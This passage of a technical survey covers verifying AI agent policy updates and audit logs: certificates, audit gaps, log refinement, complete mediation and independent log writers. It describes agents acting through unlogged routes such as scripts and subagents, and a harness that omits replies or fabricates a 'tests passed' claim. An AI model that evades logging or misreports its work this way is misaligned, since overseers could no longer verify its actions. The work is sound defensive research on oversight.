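A *simulation certificate* covers other edits to policies with finite quotas. A Python program proposes pairs of usage counts, one for the old policy and one for the new. The proof system Lean then checks that the starting counts form a pair. It also checks that, for every pair, if the old policy has enough quota left for a call, the new one does too, and the counts after the call form another pair. Because Lean checks both these certificates and structural ones, a mistake in the Python program's proposal cannot produce a false certificate. If neither method works, the result is inconclusive and does not show that the update breaks anything.

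In an audit, the reviewer wants to know whether the update adds sequences. The theorem doesn't depend on which policy came first, so the reviewer can swap them and check whether the March policy allows every workflow that the April policy allows. An update that cuts the send quota from two to one passes this reversed test, because the March policy differs from April's only in having a higher quota. An update that raises the quota from one to two fails, because April allows "send, send" and March does not.

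### What the certificates assume

The proofs assume that the system handles one call at a time, so they do not cover overlapping calls, such as two calls that both need the last use of a permission.

The paper also assumes that outside services return the same results under both policies. Its report-sending example depends on this because the agent looks up Alice's address in a company directory and may send only to the address it finds. If the directory returns a different address in April, the old workflow may no longer work, even if the operator preserved the permissions.

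Finally, tools must do only what they declare. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool without declaring all its effects, the system allowed an undeclared deletion. The system also relies on unverified Python code to translate policies and pass calls to the tools.

One of their case studies shows how a translation can differ from the original software. Dyad, an open-source app builder, raised its free quota from five to ten messages per time window. Agenra certified this change. With two kinds of message, all 63 sequences allowed before the change were among the 2,047 allowed after it. Dyad also refunds failed messages and resets the quota when the window expires, but the Agenra model does neither, so the result covers only successful messages sent one after another within one window.

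### Tests on revised policies

Shivakumar and colleagues tested the certificates on 51 revisions they wrote themselves. These included all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions, along with changes to quotas, resources, arguments and lookups. A separate program explored every possible sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved all old workflows and 30 did not. Structural certificates covered 16 of the 21 and simulation certificates covered the other five. Neither kind certified any of the 30. The two methods made no errors on this set, but that does not show how well they would handle the changes operators make in practice.

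They also made 67 small changes to policies automatically:

| Effect of the change | Policies |
|---|---|
| Allowed something forbidden | 5 |
| Lost useful behaviour | 22 |
| Did both | 2 |
| Changed neither result | 31 |
| Produced a policy the system could not read | 7 |

Lost behaviour was more than three times as common as added forbidden behaviour. Users would probably tell an operator about a lost workflow, but perhaps nobody would complain about an extra permission.

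An update can receive a preservation certificate and still break a task's rules, as the report-sending task shows. The agent may look up Alice's address once and send her the public part of a report once. Raising the lookup quota to two lets it recheck the address, and raising the send quota to two lets it send the report again if a reviewer also approves the second send. Agenra certifies both updates because each only raises a quota, but the second breaks the rule that the report is sent at most once.

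They searched possible runs for the second send. With a send quota of one, the search covered about 12.3 million points in runs of up to eight events, took 154 seconds, and found no violation. With a quota of two, it found the repeated send. Runs of up to six events had required only 66,575 points, so this kind of search soon becomes impractical as runs get longer.

Certificates require much less computation. In a timing study of structural certificates, the typical check took between 70 and 142 milliseconds. The work still grows quickly with the number of resources the agent has to look up during a run. One policy with five such resources needed a table of 472,392 rows, more than twice the checker's limit.

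### A precedent in computer networks

Network engineers face a similar problem when they change how traffic moves between routers. A path is a sequence of routers, and an update should change some paths and leave the rest alone. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Rela, a tool that checks whether an update does this, and reports testing it on Alibaba Cloud's worldwide network, which has more than a thousand routers and about a million classes of traffic.

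Engineers took four attempts over three weeks to make one change, which was meant to move traffic out of region B. The first attempt had no effect. The second moved the traffic, but a typo also diverted other traffic. The engineers found the typo among 46 differences but missed that the moved traffic still passed through a router in region B. They fixed the typo in the third attempt and the route in the fourth.

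With Rela, an engineer writes a short specification of the intended change and adds that all other paths must stay the same. Rela turns the specification into two transformations, applies one to the old paths and the other to the new paths, and uses finite automata to check that the resulting sets are equal. Where nothing should change, the transformations leave the paths unchanged, so the old and new sets must match exactly. Where traffic should move, they replace both the old route and any acceptable new route with the same placeholder. A path that took a wrong route is not replaced, so it appears as a difference.

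When Xu and colleagues ran Rela on the second attempt, it returned 15 counterexamples to the intended move and 24 to the requirement that nothing else change. Rela had found both faults at once, which would have made the third attempt unnecessary. On the first attempt, it had also reported harmless side effects, so Xu and colleagues extended the specification to permit them and prevent Rela from reporting them again.

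Xu and colleagues then applied Rela to every change that the network's technical committee had reviewed as high-risk between June 2023 and January 2024. Rela could fully express the intended effect on traffic for 97 per cent of these changes, and 93 per cent needed fewer than ten basic statements. Half needed only one statement, that no path should change, which took 93 seconds to check. Four in five changes took less than 20 minutes to check, and the slowest took 150 minutes. They measured these times on a machine with 96 processor cores, using one recent copy of the network because the historical copies were not available.

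An operator could specify an agent update in the same way. For example, the April version may add calendar invitations but must otherwise allow only what the March version allowed. The reviewer would delete the invitations from every sequence the April version allows and check that the March version allows each resulting sequence.

Agents are harder to check than this network for two reasons. First, an agent's permissions may depend on the order and number of its actions, but Rela covers networks that treat each packet without regard to earlier ones, and it cannot limit the number of paths. Second, the engineers have a simulator that computes the paths traffic will take, whereas a policy only shows which sequences of actions an agent may take.

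## Comparing what two sets of records let an auditor decide

A reviewer who knows which sequences of actions an agent can take must still compare the records those sequences leave. A missing field is easy to spot, but when the logging rules are general database queries, no program can always tell whether a policy question can be answered from the log. An algorithm can decide gap containment if the agent, its logging software and the policy together have finitely many states.

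### Missing fields

Nian and colleagues give each policy a list of required fields. For example, a rule that a person must approve every email to an outsider might require the recipient, the approval and the time of each. They define a policy as decidable only if the entries together supply every required field. Their result that a policy is undecidable when one required field is missing from every relevant entry follows directly from this definition. A reviewer can therefore check each policy's list for a field that the March format had and the April format lacks.

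An update can pass this check and still create a gap. If an agent emails two outsiders and the log keeps only the first recipient, the entries together contain a recipient, so this result does not apply, but the auditor cannot judge the second email. An update can also fail the check without creating a gap, for example by dropping the recipient from the log while restricting the mail tool to the firm's lawyers. The required fields therefore depend on what the agent can do, and the reviewer has to revise the list when the agent's permissions change.

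Missing entries cause a related difficulty. If a log contains no approval, the agent may have skipped that stage, or the software may have failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that telling these cases apart may require explicit markers at the start and end of each stage, and they leave the problem open.

A policy may also depend on facts that later change, such as who belongs to a group of approved recipients. *An Audit Logic for Accountability*, by Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, describes log entries that store an action together with the conditions that held at the time and any obligations that came with it. In their example, people over 21 may drink alcohol if they pay $10. Alice's entry for a beer includes certified facts that she is over 21 and that beer is alcoholic, and refers to her payment. An auditor can check the entry later without looking up her age.

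In their system, the person under audit has to justify the action. A firm that adopts this convention can treat a missing record of approval as a violation, so it always gets a verdict. But an agent that obtained approval can wrongly fail the audit if its operator kept a poor log.

### Computing the old record from the new one

A new log format *refines* an old one if a program can compute the old record from the new one, for every path the updated configuration can take. If the update also adds no behaviour, refinement guarantees gap containment. A reviewer can test refinement by looking for two paths with the same new record but different old records. If there are none, the new format refines the old one.

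When every call writes exactly one entry, in order, the reviewer can compare single entries instead of whole records. An SMT solver can search for two calls that produce the same entry under the new configuration but different entries under the old one. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves a property of this kind for its agent design. Each of five kinds of step adds exactly one entry to the audit log, and no step changes or removes earlier entries.

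Suppose the March log records each email's full address and its size, rounded up to the next megabyte. The table compares three possible April formats.

| April format | Can a program compute the March entry? | Can an auditor tell whether the email went to jo@hartlaw.example? |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox name, domain, and size in bytes | Yes | Yes |
| Domain, and size in megabytes | No | Not if it went to that domain |
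| Hash of the address, and size in megabytes | No | Yes, in practice |

In the first format, a program joins the mailbox name and domain with an "@" and rounds up the size. The second format fails because an email to Jo and one of the same size to a colleague, Sam, leave the same entry. A solver would return those two calls as a counterexample.

The third format replaces the address with a *hash*, a short code computed from the address. With a good hash function, nobody can practically work backwards from the code or find two addresses that share one. The format fails the refinement test because no program can recover an arbitrary address from the log. But an auditor can still check whether an email went to Jo by hashing Jo's address and comparing the codes. An operator might prefer this format for privacy, and a reviewer who insisted on refinement would reject it even though the auditor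 can still check the rule.

Logs often pass through several formats before an auditor reads them. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues give the example of software that writes entries in a common event format, stores them in database tables and later exports them as JSON, a text format for structured data. They use *monotone* conversions, meaning that if one log contains at least as much information as another, it still does after both are converted. This lets them relate a stored log to the specification of what it should contain. A monotone conversion can still lose information, because even a program that turned every log into an empty file would be monotone. The reviewer should therefore test refinement on the records the auditor receives.

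### When logging rules are database queries

Database researchers call the stored result of a query a *view*. *Views and Queries* (Nash, Segoufin and Vianu, 2010) studies when a set of views *determines* another query, meaning that the query has the same answer on any two databases with the same views. For an audit, the database holds the facts of a run, the views are its log, and the query is the policy question. If the agent could produce any database, the log determines the policy question exactly when the audit gap is empty. Refinement has the same form, except that the new log must determine the old log instead of the policy question.

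A log can determine an answer that is hard to extract from it. Suppose a log lists only which pairs of agents are linked by a chain of three delegations and which by a chain of four. No combination of threes and fours adds up to five, yet the log determines which pairs are linked by a chain of five. Nash and colleagues credit the underlying example to Foto Afrati. Agent *x* is linked to agent *y* by a chain of five exactly when there is an agent *z* such that:

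- a chain of four leads from *x* to *z*, and
- every agent with a chain of three to *z* also has a chain of four to *y*.

If there is a chain of five from *x* to *y*, let *z* be the last agent before *y*. Adding one delegation then turns any chain of three to *z* into a chain of four to *y*. Conversely, suppose the two conditions hold. The agent right after *x* on the chain to *z* has a chain of three to *z*, so it also has a chain of four to *y*. Adding the delegation from *x* gives a chain of five. An auditor who only joined log entries would miss this and wrongly report the question as undecidable.

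Nash and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide determinacy for every case in which the views and the question are unions of conjunctive queries, even for one fixed set of views with only the question varying. They left open the case without unions. Tomasz Gogacz and Jerzy Marcinkowski showed in *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (2015) that this case is also undecidable if databases may be infinite. Their *Red Spider Meets a Rainworm* (2016) proved the same for finite databases, which is the version that matters for audits because a finished run leaves finitely many facts. *Can One Escape Red Chains?* (2018) adds another undecidable case, in which the views and the question are queries for pairs of objects linked by a path that fits a pattern, such as a chain of delegations of any length.

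Unlike determinacy, containment of conjunctive queries is always decidable. A reviewer may still settle determinacy for a particular log and policy by finding a proof or a counterexample, or by using an algorithm for a restricted class of queries.

*A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for deciding whether logs that only filter rows and drop columns contain enough information to answer a question. The question may combine several tables but may not use any table twice. With only one table, the condition is that every row that belongs in the answer appears in at least one log, and every row that would look the same in that log gives the same answer.

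Suppose a log lists the recipients of emails over 5 megabytes. An auditor who can recognise outsiders by their addresses can tell from the log which outsiders received such an email, but not who received one over 10 megabytes. A run that sends Jo a 7-megabyte email leaves the same list as a run that sends her both that email and a 12-megabyte one. An SMT solver can find such counterexamples when the filters use conditions it can decide. Zhang and colleagues call their result quite limited because real views often combine tables, but many agent logs only filter calls and drop fields.

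### Searching for two paths with the same record

An algorithm can also find gaps when the configuration behaves like a machine with finitely many states. The state must include everything that affects later actions, later log entries or the verdict. For simplicity, we assume each action writes at most one log entry.

The reviewer runs two copies of the machine in parallel from the same state. When one copy takes an action that writes an entry, the other must take an action, possibly a different one, that writes an identical entry. When an action writes nothing, one copy takes it while the other waits. The two copies therefore always leave the same record.

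The search visits every pair of states that the copies can reach in this way. If one copy has complied and the other has broken the rule in any pair where both runs could end, an auditor cannot tell apart the two paths that led there. If there is no such pair, every path is auditable. The audit in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* starts from one log, whereas the paired search covers every possible log.

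Take an invented agent that can request approvals and make payments in any order. Its policy requires a new approval before each payment, but nothing stops the agent from breaking this rule. The March log records every payment but only the first approval in each run, because the harness discards later ones as duplicates. A run can end at any point. Five states are enough to describe this configuration:

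| State | What has happened | Next state after an approval | Next state after a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 2 (logged) | 4 |
| 2 | The agent has an unused approval | 2 (not logged) | 3 |
| 3 | The agent has complied but has no unused approval | 2 (not logged) | 5 |
| 4 | The agent has broken the rule and never had an approval | 5 (logged) | 4 |
| 5 | The agent has broken the rule and has had an approval | 5 (not logged) | 5 |

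The paired search finds a gap in four steps:

1. Both copies start in state 1 and obtain an approval. The log records it, and both move to state 2.
2. Both make a payment and move to state 3.
3. The first copy obtains another approval and returns to state 2. The log does not record this, so the second copy waits in state 3.
4. Both make a payment. The first copy moves to state 3 and has complied. The second moves to state 5 and has broken the rule.

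The first path is "approval, payment, approval, payment" and the second is "approval, payment, payment". Both leave a log with one approval followed by two payments, so neither path is auditable. With five states, the search has only 25 pairs to visit, and the same mechanical procedure would work with thousands.

### What engineers call diagnosability

Engineers developed the paired search to find out whether sensors can reveal faults in a machine. Meera Sampath and colleagues introduced this property, called *diagnosability*, in 1995. According to *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019), the original tests took exponential time. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) cites two later polynomial-time tests, one by Jiang, Kumar and colleagues and one by Yoo and Lafortune. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* explains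 that a machine paired with itself, known as a *twin plant*, tracks all pairs of runs with the same observations. The twin plant's size is only quadratic in that of the original machine.

Those tests assume that the machine never stops and never runs forever without producing an observation. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) shows that they usually fail without these assumptions. Neither assumption is safe for agents, because their runs normally end and an agent could call an unlogged tool repeatedly. *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* describes a polynomial-time test for diagnosability that needs neither assumption. The search for an audit gap also needs neither, because it compares finite paths where they end.

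Diagnosability, unlike auditability, allows a delay, because an observer only has to become certain of a fault after finitely many further events. Suppose the agent's log does not show which payments had approval, but a bank statement that arrives the next day does. A violation is then diagnosable, even though an auditor who reads the log on the day of the payment cannot establish it. Before comparing two configurations, the reviewer has to decide when the auditor will read the record and include every entry that will have arrived by then.

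Diagnosability is also one-sided, because it requires that an observer eventually detect each fault but does not require the observer to ever confirm that a run was fault-free. An operator who wants to prove that its agent complied needs that confirmation too, so the search for a gap treats "faulty" and "fault-free" verdicts alike.

The problem becomes harder when several auditors hold separate logs and cannot combine them. *Co-diagnosability* requires that at least one of them detect each fault from their own log. *A remark on diagnosability verification* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a 2011 paper was wrong to claim a polynomial-time test for this property, and that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which makes such a test unlikely. If the auditors can merge their logs into one, with all entries in the order they occurred, the reviewer can use the ordinary paired search.

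### Deciding gap containment

Finding one pair of paths proves that a gap exists, but a reviewer who compares two configurations needs to know which paths are in each gap. No published work appears to give a procedure for this comparison. The following one combines the paired search with standard results about automata:

1. Pair the approved configuration C with a copy of itself, as before.
2. Turn the paired machine into an automaton that reads only the first copy's actions. The second copy's actions become hidden moves, which the automaton can choose freely.
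3. Let the automaton accept whenever the two copies have different verdicts and both runs can end.
4. Build a second automaton from the updated configuration C′ in the same way.
5. Check whether the first automaton accepts every path that the second accepts.

The automaton from C accepts a path exactly when some other path leaves the same record and has the opposite verdict, so it accepts exactly the paths in Gap(C). Gap(C) is therefore a *regular language*, which is a set that a finite automaton can recognise. If the machine for C has *n* states, the automaton has at most *n*² states, so building it takes little computation.

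Step 5 is the same inclusion test that compares two permission policies. It takes the most computation because both automata are nondeterministic. The test is in PSPACE, so an algorithm can do it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the automata, though it may take exponential time. The same procedure checks coverage preservation if the reviewer first removes from Gap(C′) every path that C could not take.

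In the payment example, the March gap contains every run that begins with an approval and includes at least two payments. A run that begins with a payment breaks the rule whatever happens next, and the log shows it. A run that begins with an approval and includes at most one payment always complies.

Suppose the April update stops logging approvals altogether. The log then shows only the number of payments, so every run with at least one payment is in the gap. The inclusion test fails, and the shortest counterexample is a run with a single payment and no approval. The log of that run would have proved the violation in March, but in April the same log could also have come from a run in which the agent obtained approval first. If the April update had logged every approval, the gap would have been empty and the update would have passed.

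A simpler test checks only whether C′ has any gap. It searches for a reachable pair of states with different verdicts, which takes polynomial time in the number of states and transitions. The test cannot distinguish the March log from the April log that omits approvals, since both have gaps. But it is enough if the approved configuration had no gap, because gap containment then requires only that the updated one have none either. An operator who closes every gap before the first review therefore reduces the computation needed for later reviews.

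When the approved configuration does have a gap, the comparison can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Deciding whether a nondeterministic automaton N that accepts at least one string accepts every string is a known PSPACE-complete problem. Suppose that, in the approved configuration, runs that break the rule can write any string to the log, while compliant runs can write only strings that N accepts. Every compliant run then shares its record with a run that broke the rule, but a run that broke the rule shares its record with a compliant one only if N accepts the string. Now suppose an update switches off all logging, which puts every run in the gap. Gap containment holds exactly when every run was already in the gap before the update, which is true exactly when N accepts every string.

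*Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* reports the same complexity for *opacity*, a privacy property that requires every secret run to look to an eavesdropper like some run that is not secret. If the secret runs are the policy violations and the eavesdropper is the auditor, a configuration is opaque when every violation lies in its audit gap, where the auditor cannot tell it from a compliant run.

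The number of states is a more practical obstacle. A configuration with 20 independent yes-or-no variables can have about a million states, which gives about a trillion pairs. Each further variable doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of pairs. An analyst can reduce these numbers by leaving out details or grouping values, for example by replacing each email address with "approved" or "not approved".

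Grouping can make different records look the same, which enlarges the gap in the model. Like overstating what an agent can do, grouping is safe for the updated configuration, but applying it to the approved one can hide a new gap.

### Proving that a log contains what it should

A reviewer could also compare specifications of what the two logs should contain, provided each log matches its specification. As Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues define it, a matching log is *complete*, meaning it contains all the information the specification requires for a run, and *sound*, meaning it contains nothing more. An incomplete log may omit somebody who read a leaked file, while one full of unnecessary entries can become too large to use. Any query on a log with both properties returns the same answer as it would on an ideal log.

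They also describe a program that inserts logging code into existing software. It handles rules that log a call to one function if the software has already called certain others, with conditions on their arguments and timing. For a small model language, they prove that the rewritten software behaves as before and that its logs are sound and complete. They built a tool on the same design for OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system, so that administrators could write logging rules separately from the program. The proofs assume that the compiler and the system that runs the program work correctly, and do not cover later tampering with the log. *Correct Audit Logging in Concurrent Systems with Negative Triggers* (Amir-Mohammadian, 2021) extends the approach to rules that depend on an event not having happened. An operator could use such a rule to log payments made without prior approval.

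Comparing specifications by how much information they require can mislead a reviewer. Suppose a medical records system's old log lists each patient file that a user read after overriding access controls. The new log lists every patient file that anyone read, but does not record overrides. It contains every entry in the old log, so it ranks at least as high by this measure. But an auditor can no longer tell which reads followed an override. With the old log, an auditor knew that any read not listed had not followed an override, and the measure does not count what an auditor learns from missing entries. The refinement test detects the problem because no program can pick out the old entries from the new log.

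### Checking what an incomplete log allows

Garg and colleagues give an algorithm for auditing a policy against a log that may be incomplete. It checks every condition that the log has enough information to check, and returns a *residual policy* containing the rest. When more information arrives, the auditor runs the algorithm again on the residual policy.

One of their policies, based on US health privacy law, lets a hospital send a patient's health information if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient consented beforehand. Suppose the log shows that a hospital sent Alice's medication list to Dr Bob for a purpose labelled "surgery". It also shows that Dr Bob is Alice's doctor, and its complete list of consents contains none from her. The algorithm removes the conditions that these facts settle, leaving a person to decide only whether surgery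 is a form of treatment. If the log did not cover consents, the residual policy would be satisfied if either surgery is a form of treatment or Alice had consented.

The policy applies to all of the infinitely many possible messages. The algorithm still finishes because Garg and colleagues restrict how a policy can refer to messages, so it only needs to check the finitely many in the log. They prove that any later, fuller version of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the residual one, and that the residual policy contains only conditions whose truth can't be determined from the current log.

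A reviewer could run the algorithm on the old and new logs of the same test run and compare the results. If the new residual policy includes a question about consent that the old one did not, the update has removed information about consent. The comparison shows the operator what to restore, but it covers only the runs the reviewer tests.

The algorithm can also leave open questions that an auditor could answer. If an update removes the recipient from the log, but the mail tool can send only to the firm's lawyers, the residual policy will still contain the question of who received each email unless the reviewer adds the tool's restriction to the log as a fact. So a non-empty residual policy is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the path is in the gap.

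An auditor may not need to read the log in plain text. *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (2015) adapts the algorithm to encrypted logs, and one version uses a special data structure to compare the times of events. As with the hashed email addresses, the auditor can decide whether the agent followed a rule without seeing everything it did.

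## Checking that the records are written on every path

The comparisons so far assume that the software writes every log entry its logging rules require. If an agent can act by a route that the logging code does not cover, an update can pass every comparison and still leave actions unrecorded. A reviewer therefore has to check that every action the policy covers goes through a component that records it, and that the auditor can trust that component.

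In security engineering, *complete mediation* means that every access to a protected object must pass the check that governs it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975). They were concerned with permissions, but a checkpoint that every action passes is also the natural place to write a log.

### Checkpoints in the Linux kernel

Around 2001, developers were adding *hooks* to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A hook calls a security module, which can refuse an operation such as writing to a file. Programs send requests to the kernel through a single boundary, but the developers put the hooks deeper inside, next to the operations, so that the kernel would check the same object it then used. This made it hard to confirm that the hooks covered every access to protected data, because almost any kernel function can touch that data.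 Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards (2002), in *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, count 216 hooks in one version and consider it impractical to verify them by hand.

Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, automated the check:

1. Mark every file, socket or other protected object "unchecked" where a function first obtains it.
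2. Change the mark to "checked" once a hook has approved the object.
3. Require the mark "checked" wherever a function reads or changes the object's contents.

A program called CQUAL then traces the marks through the source code and reports any path by which an unchecked object reaches a function that requires a checked one. Because CQUAL analyzes the code without running it, it also covers paths that tests rarely exercise.

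CQUAL reported 524 possible violations in four parts of the kernel. Most were false alarms, many of them caused by functions that only initialise an object or count its users. Marking those functions as safe removed about three quarters of the reports.

One report led to the discovery of a flaw that an attacker could exploit. When a program tried to lock a file, the kernel used the file's number to look it up and check it, then looked up the number again before locking the file. Between the two lookups, another part of the program could assign the number to a different file, which the kernel would then lock without checking. Ordinary tests would probably have missed this, because programs don't normally swap files at that moment.

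In another report, a program could read the same data in two ways. If it used the ordinary read function, a hook checked every read, but if it mapped the file into its own memory, it could keep reading without further checks. The developers said that checking every read was optional, and they documented the exception.

A path can also go through a hook that checks the wrong thing. Jaeger and colleagues recorded the kernel as it ran and looked for operations that usually, but not always, had a particular check. They found that one request could reset a file's registered owner without the permission this change normally required. The equivalent fault in a log is an entry that lacks the field the policy depends on.

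Jaeger and colleagues proposed repeating the source-code analysis for every new kernel version, which added about ten minutes to the build. Developers would compare the results with those already classified and examine only new violations, new routes to old ones, and changes to functions previously judged safe. A reviewer of agents can likewise list the unrecorded routes in the March version and examine what the April version adds to the list.

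### Routes around an agent's gateway

A gateway such as AgentCore Policy covers only the traffic that passes through it. The table shows some routes that a hypothetical document agent might use.

| Action | What the gateway can record | What else could record it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls an outside mail tool | The call and its arguments | The mail server |
| The agent edits a file with a built-in tool | Nothing | The operating system |
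| The agent runs a script that uploads a file | Nothing | A network proxy |
| A subagent calls the mail tool | The call, if the subagent's traffic uses the gateway | The mail server |

One way to cover built-in tools is to route all calls through a single part of the harness. *Metis* (2026) describes a runtime in which built-in tools, plug-ins and MCP tools go through one registry before they run. But a single call can start many actions. If the agent asks to run a script, the registry receives that request but not the script's later requests to open files or contact websites.

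*AgentBouncer* (2026) places the checkpoint lower down, intercepting system calls (the requests a running program makes to the operating system) and sending network requests through a proxy. This covers what a script does, but low-level records can be harder to judge. For example, an entry may show that a program connected to a server but not that it sent a client's contract.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* defines the agent to include the model, the code that drives it and every process they start, so subagents and scripts count as part of the agent. Mediation is complete only if none of these can act except through the gateway. A subagent with its own network connection breaks that condition, even if the gateway records everything the main agent does. The operator therefore has to isolate all of the agent's processes as well as install a gateway.

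Listing the paths can expose an exaggerated claim. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an operating system with a built-in gateway for agents. The paper's first version claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system went through the gateway. A later count found 59 paths, of which 43 pass a check, 10 only read data or touch nothing that the rules govern, and 6 reach resources without a check. Even the 10 may matter to an auditor if the policy restricts what an agent may read.

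In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring coverage.

After an update, a reviewer can list the routes again and send a harmless test action down each one. A route is not covered if its test action is missing from the record, but an action that appears shows only that the system recorded that route once.

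### Why the writer matters

A checkpoint on every route does not help an auditor if the people being audited can omit entries from the checkpoint's log. Zhao and colleagues prove this in a simple model in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The *audited party* is the agent and the team that runs it. The audited party writes its own log and may omit actions, but it never logs an action it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter those records.

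This model underlies the earlier result called *coverage*: if the agent could always have broken the policy once more without changing any independent record, no sound rule can support the claim that every action complied.

*Proof.* If the claim is false, "supported" would be wrong. If it is true, consider a second history with one extra email that broke the policy and that the audited party left out of its log. The independent records are the same in both histories by assumption, and the audited party's log is the same because it omits the email. The claim is true in one history and false in the other, so by the same-records lemma a sound rule must answer "undecidable". ∎

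If the audited party writes all the records, the log cannot support the claim, however detailed it is, because the same records could exist even if the claim were false. Likewise, if only the agent's software records that a person approved an action, the same records could exist even if nobody approved it.

Signatures and hash chains, which operators often offer as a remedy, don't reveal the omitted email. A signature shows who supplied the entries. In a *hash chain*, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. If the operator also deposits a recent hash with an outsider, it can't rebuild the whole chain unnoticed. But the omitted email was never in the log, so the log, the signature and the deposited hash are identical in both histories, and all pass verification. This is Zhao and colleagues' *integrity* result.

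Both results affect the comparison of two configurations. Suppose the March version's only record is a log that its operators write, and they can omit any entry. Suppose also that every compliant run could have included a violation, and every run with violations could have gone ahead without them. Then every path in March is in the audit gap, because a compliant run and a run with concealed violations can leave the same log. Any update that adds no new behaviour therefore satisfies gap containment, even if it switches off logging.

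Conversely, if April replaces March's independent record with a log that the operators write, the gap can grow even though the log keeps every field. A reviewer therefore has to compare who writes each record as well as what it contains.

### One claim, five states of evidence

The worked case about the firm's document agent examines one claim under five states of evidence. The claim is that each time the agent emailed an attachment outside the firm in March, a grant covered the email. A signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand, and the grant must name the recipient and identify the attachment.

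| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The configuration lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step | The claim is undecidable |
| B | The agent's log, the authorization server's log and the mail gateway's log agree about one email | That email complied |
| C | The gateway delivered a second email, for which the agent's log shows only a click in its own chat window, and the server's complete log has no grant | That email broke the policy, which contradicts the claim |
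| D | For a third email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | That email is undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | The fourth email is undecidable |

In state B, the server logged a person's approval four seconds before the gateway logged the delivery. The gateway also computed the attachment's fingerprint from the file itself, so the match does not depend on the agent's account. To support the claim about March, the auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant, not just this one.

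No surviving record contains a grant in state C or state D, but the findings differ. In state C, the server's log is complete, so the missing entry shows that the grant never existed. In state D, the firm lost the part of the log that would have recorded the grant, so the grant may have existed. The auditor should not report a violation in state D, but should report the lost log as a separate fault.

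State E shows that an independent record can also lack a necessary field. The gateway's log is proof that a fourth email went out from the agent's account, but not of who sent it. The agent may have sent it by an unlogged route, the entry may have been lost from the agent's log, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway also record which program sent each email.

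### A harness that writes false entries

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding agent, and then made Aider's harness falsify the log. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a made-up closing statement from the model that all the tests had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because it protects entries only after the harness has written them.

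Dai and colleagues also kept a *ledger* outside the harness. Any harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so they recorded at those two points. The ledger held every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They found all 14 omissions by searching for messages in the ledger that were missing from the log, and all 14 fabrications by searching for statements in the log that were missing from the ledger.

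This was an easy test, because the researchers knew what was false. For a harder test, they fixed every comparison rule in advance, then ran three harnesses a total of 84 times with another company's model. They copied 66 of the logs and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. The comparison caught 64 of these alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 original logs.

It also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. The logs of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs looked complete but omitted replies that the harness had rejected, either for this reason or because it had refused an argument.

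Careful reading was much less effective. In a related test without the ledger, one language model identified 49 per cent of altered logs and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean ones. Another identified 85 per cent of altered logs but wrongly flagged 42 per cent of clean ones. A panel of people identified 37 per cent of altered logs and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of clean ones.

The ledger depends on complete mediation, which means that every call must pass through the logging proxy. In the 84 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was that proxy, and no attempt to connect by another route succeeded. They also considered that an operator might rewrite the ledger. The model's provider keeps its own copy of each call, and its copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly.

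A harness can also give the model false results. In another experiment, added code changed a failing test result into a passing one before it reached the model or the log, so the recorded messages and the log contained the same false result. But the ledger also held the test program's exit code, which shows whether the program succeeded, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change. The ledger can still miss changes to the text of a run's last tool output, because the harness never sends that output back to the model.

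### Reconciling changes with log entries

Auditors use *reconciliation* to mean comparing two records in both directions. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) defines a version that compares the changes an agent made with the successful actions in its log. It groups both by kind of action and target, such as "email to the lawyers", and requires each group to have as many changes as logged actions.

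| What happened (invented) | Actual emails | Logged emails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emailed the newspaper without logging it | Lawyers 1, newspaper 1 | Lawyers 1 |
| The log contains an email that the agent never sent | Lawyers 1 | Lawyers 2 |
| A check approved an email to the lawyers, but it went to the newspaper | Newspaper 1 | Lawyers 1 |

An action that fails halfway can also cause a mismatch. Its log entry is marked as failed, so the comparison leaves the entry out but still includes any change the action made before failing.

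The numbers can match a wrong explanation. One unlogged email to the newspaper and one invented entry for the lawyers would together produce the same totals as a single misdirected email. The reviewer knows something is wrong but has to investigate further to find out what.

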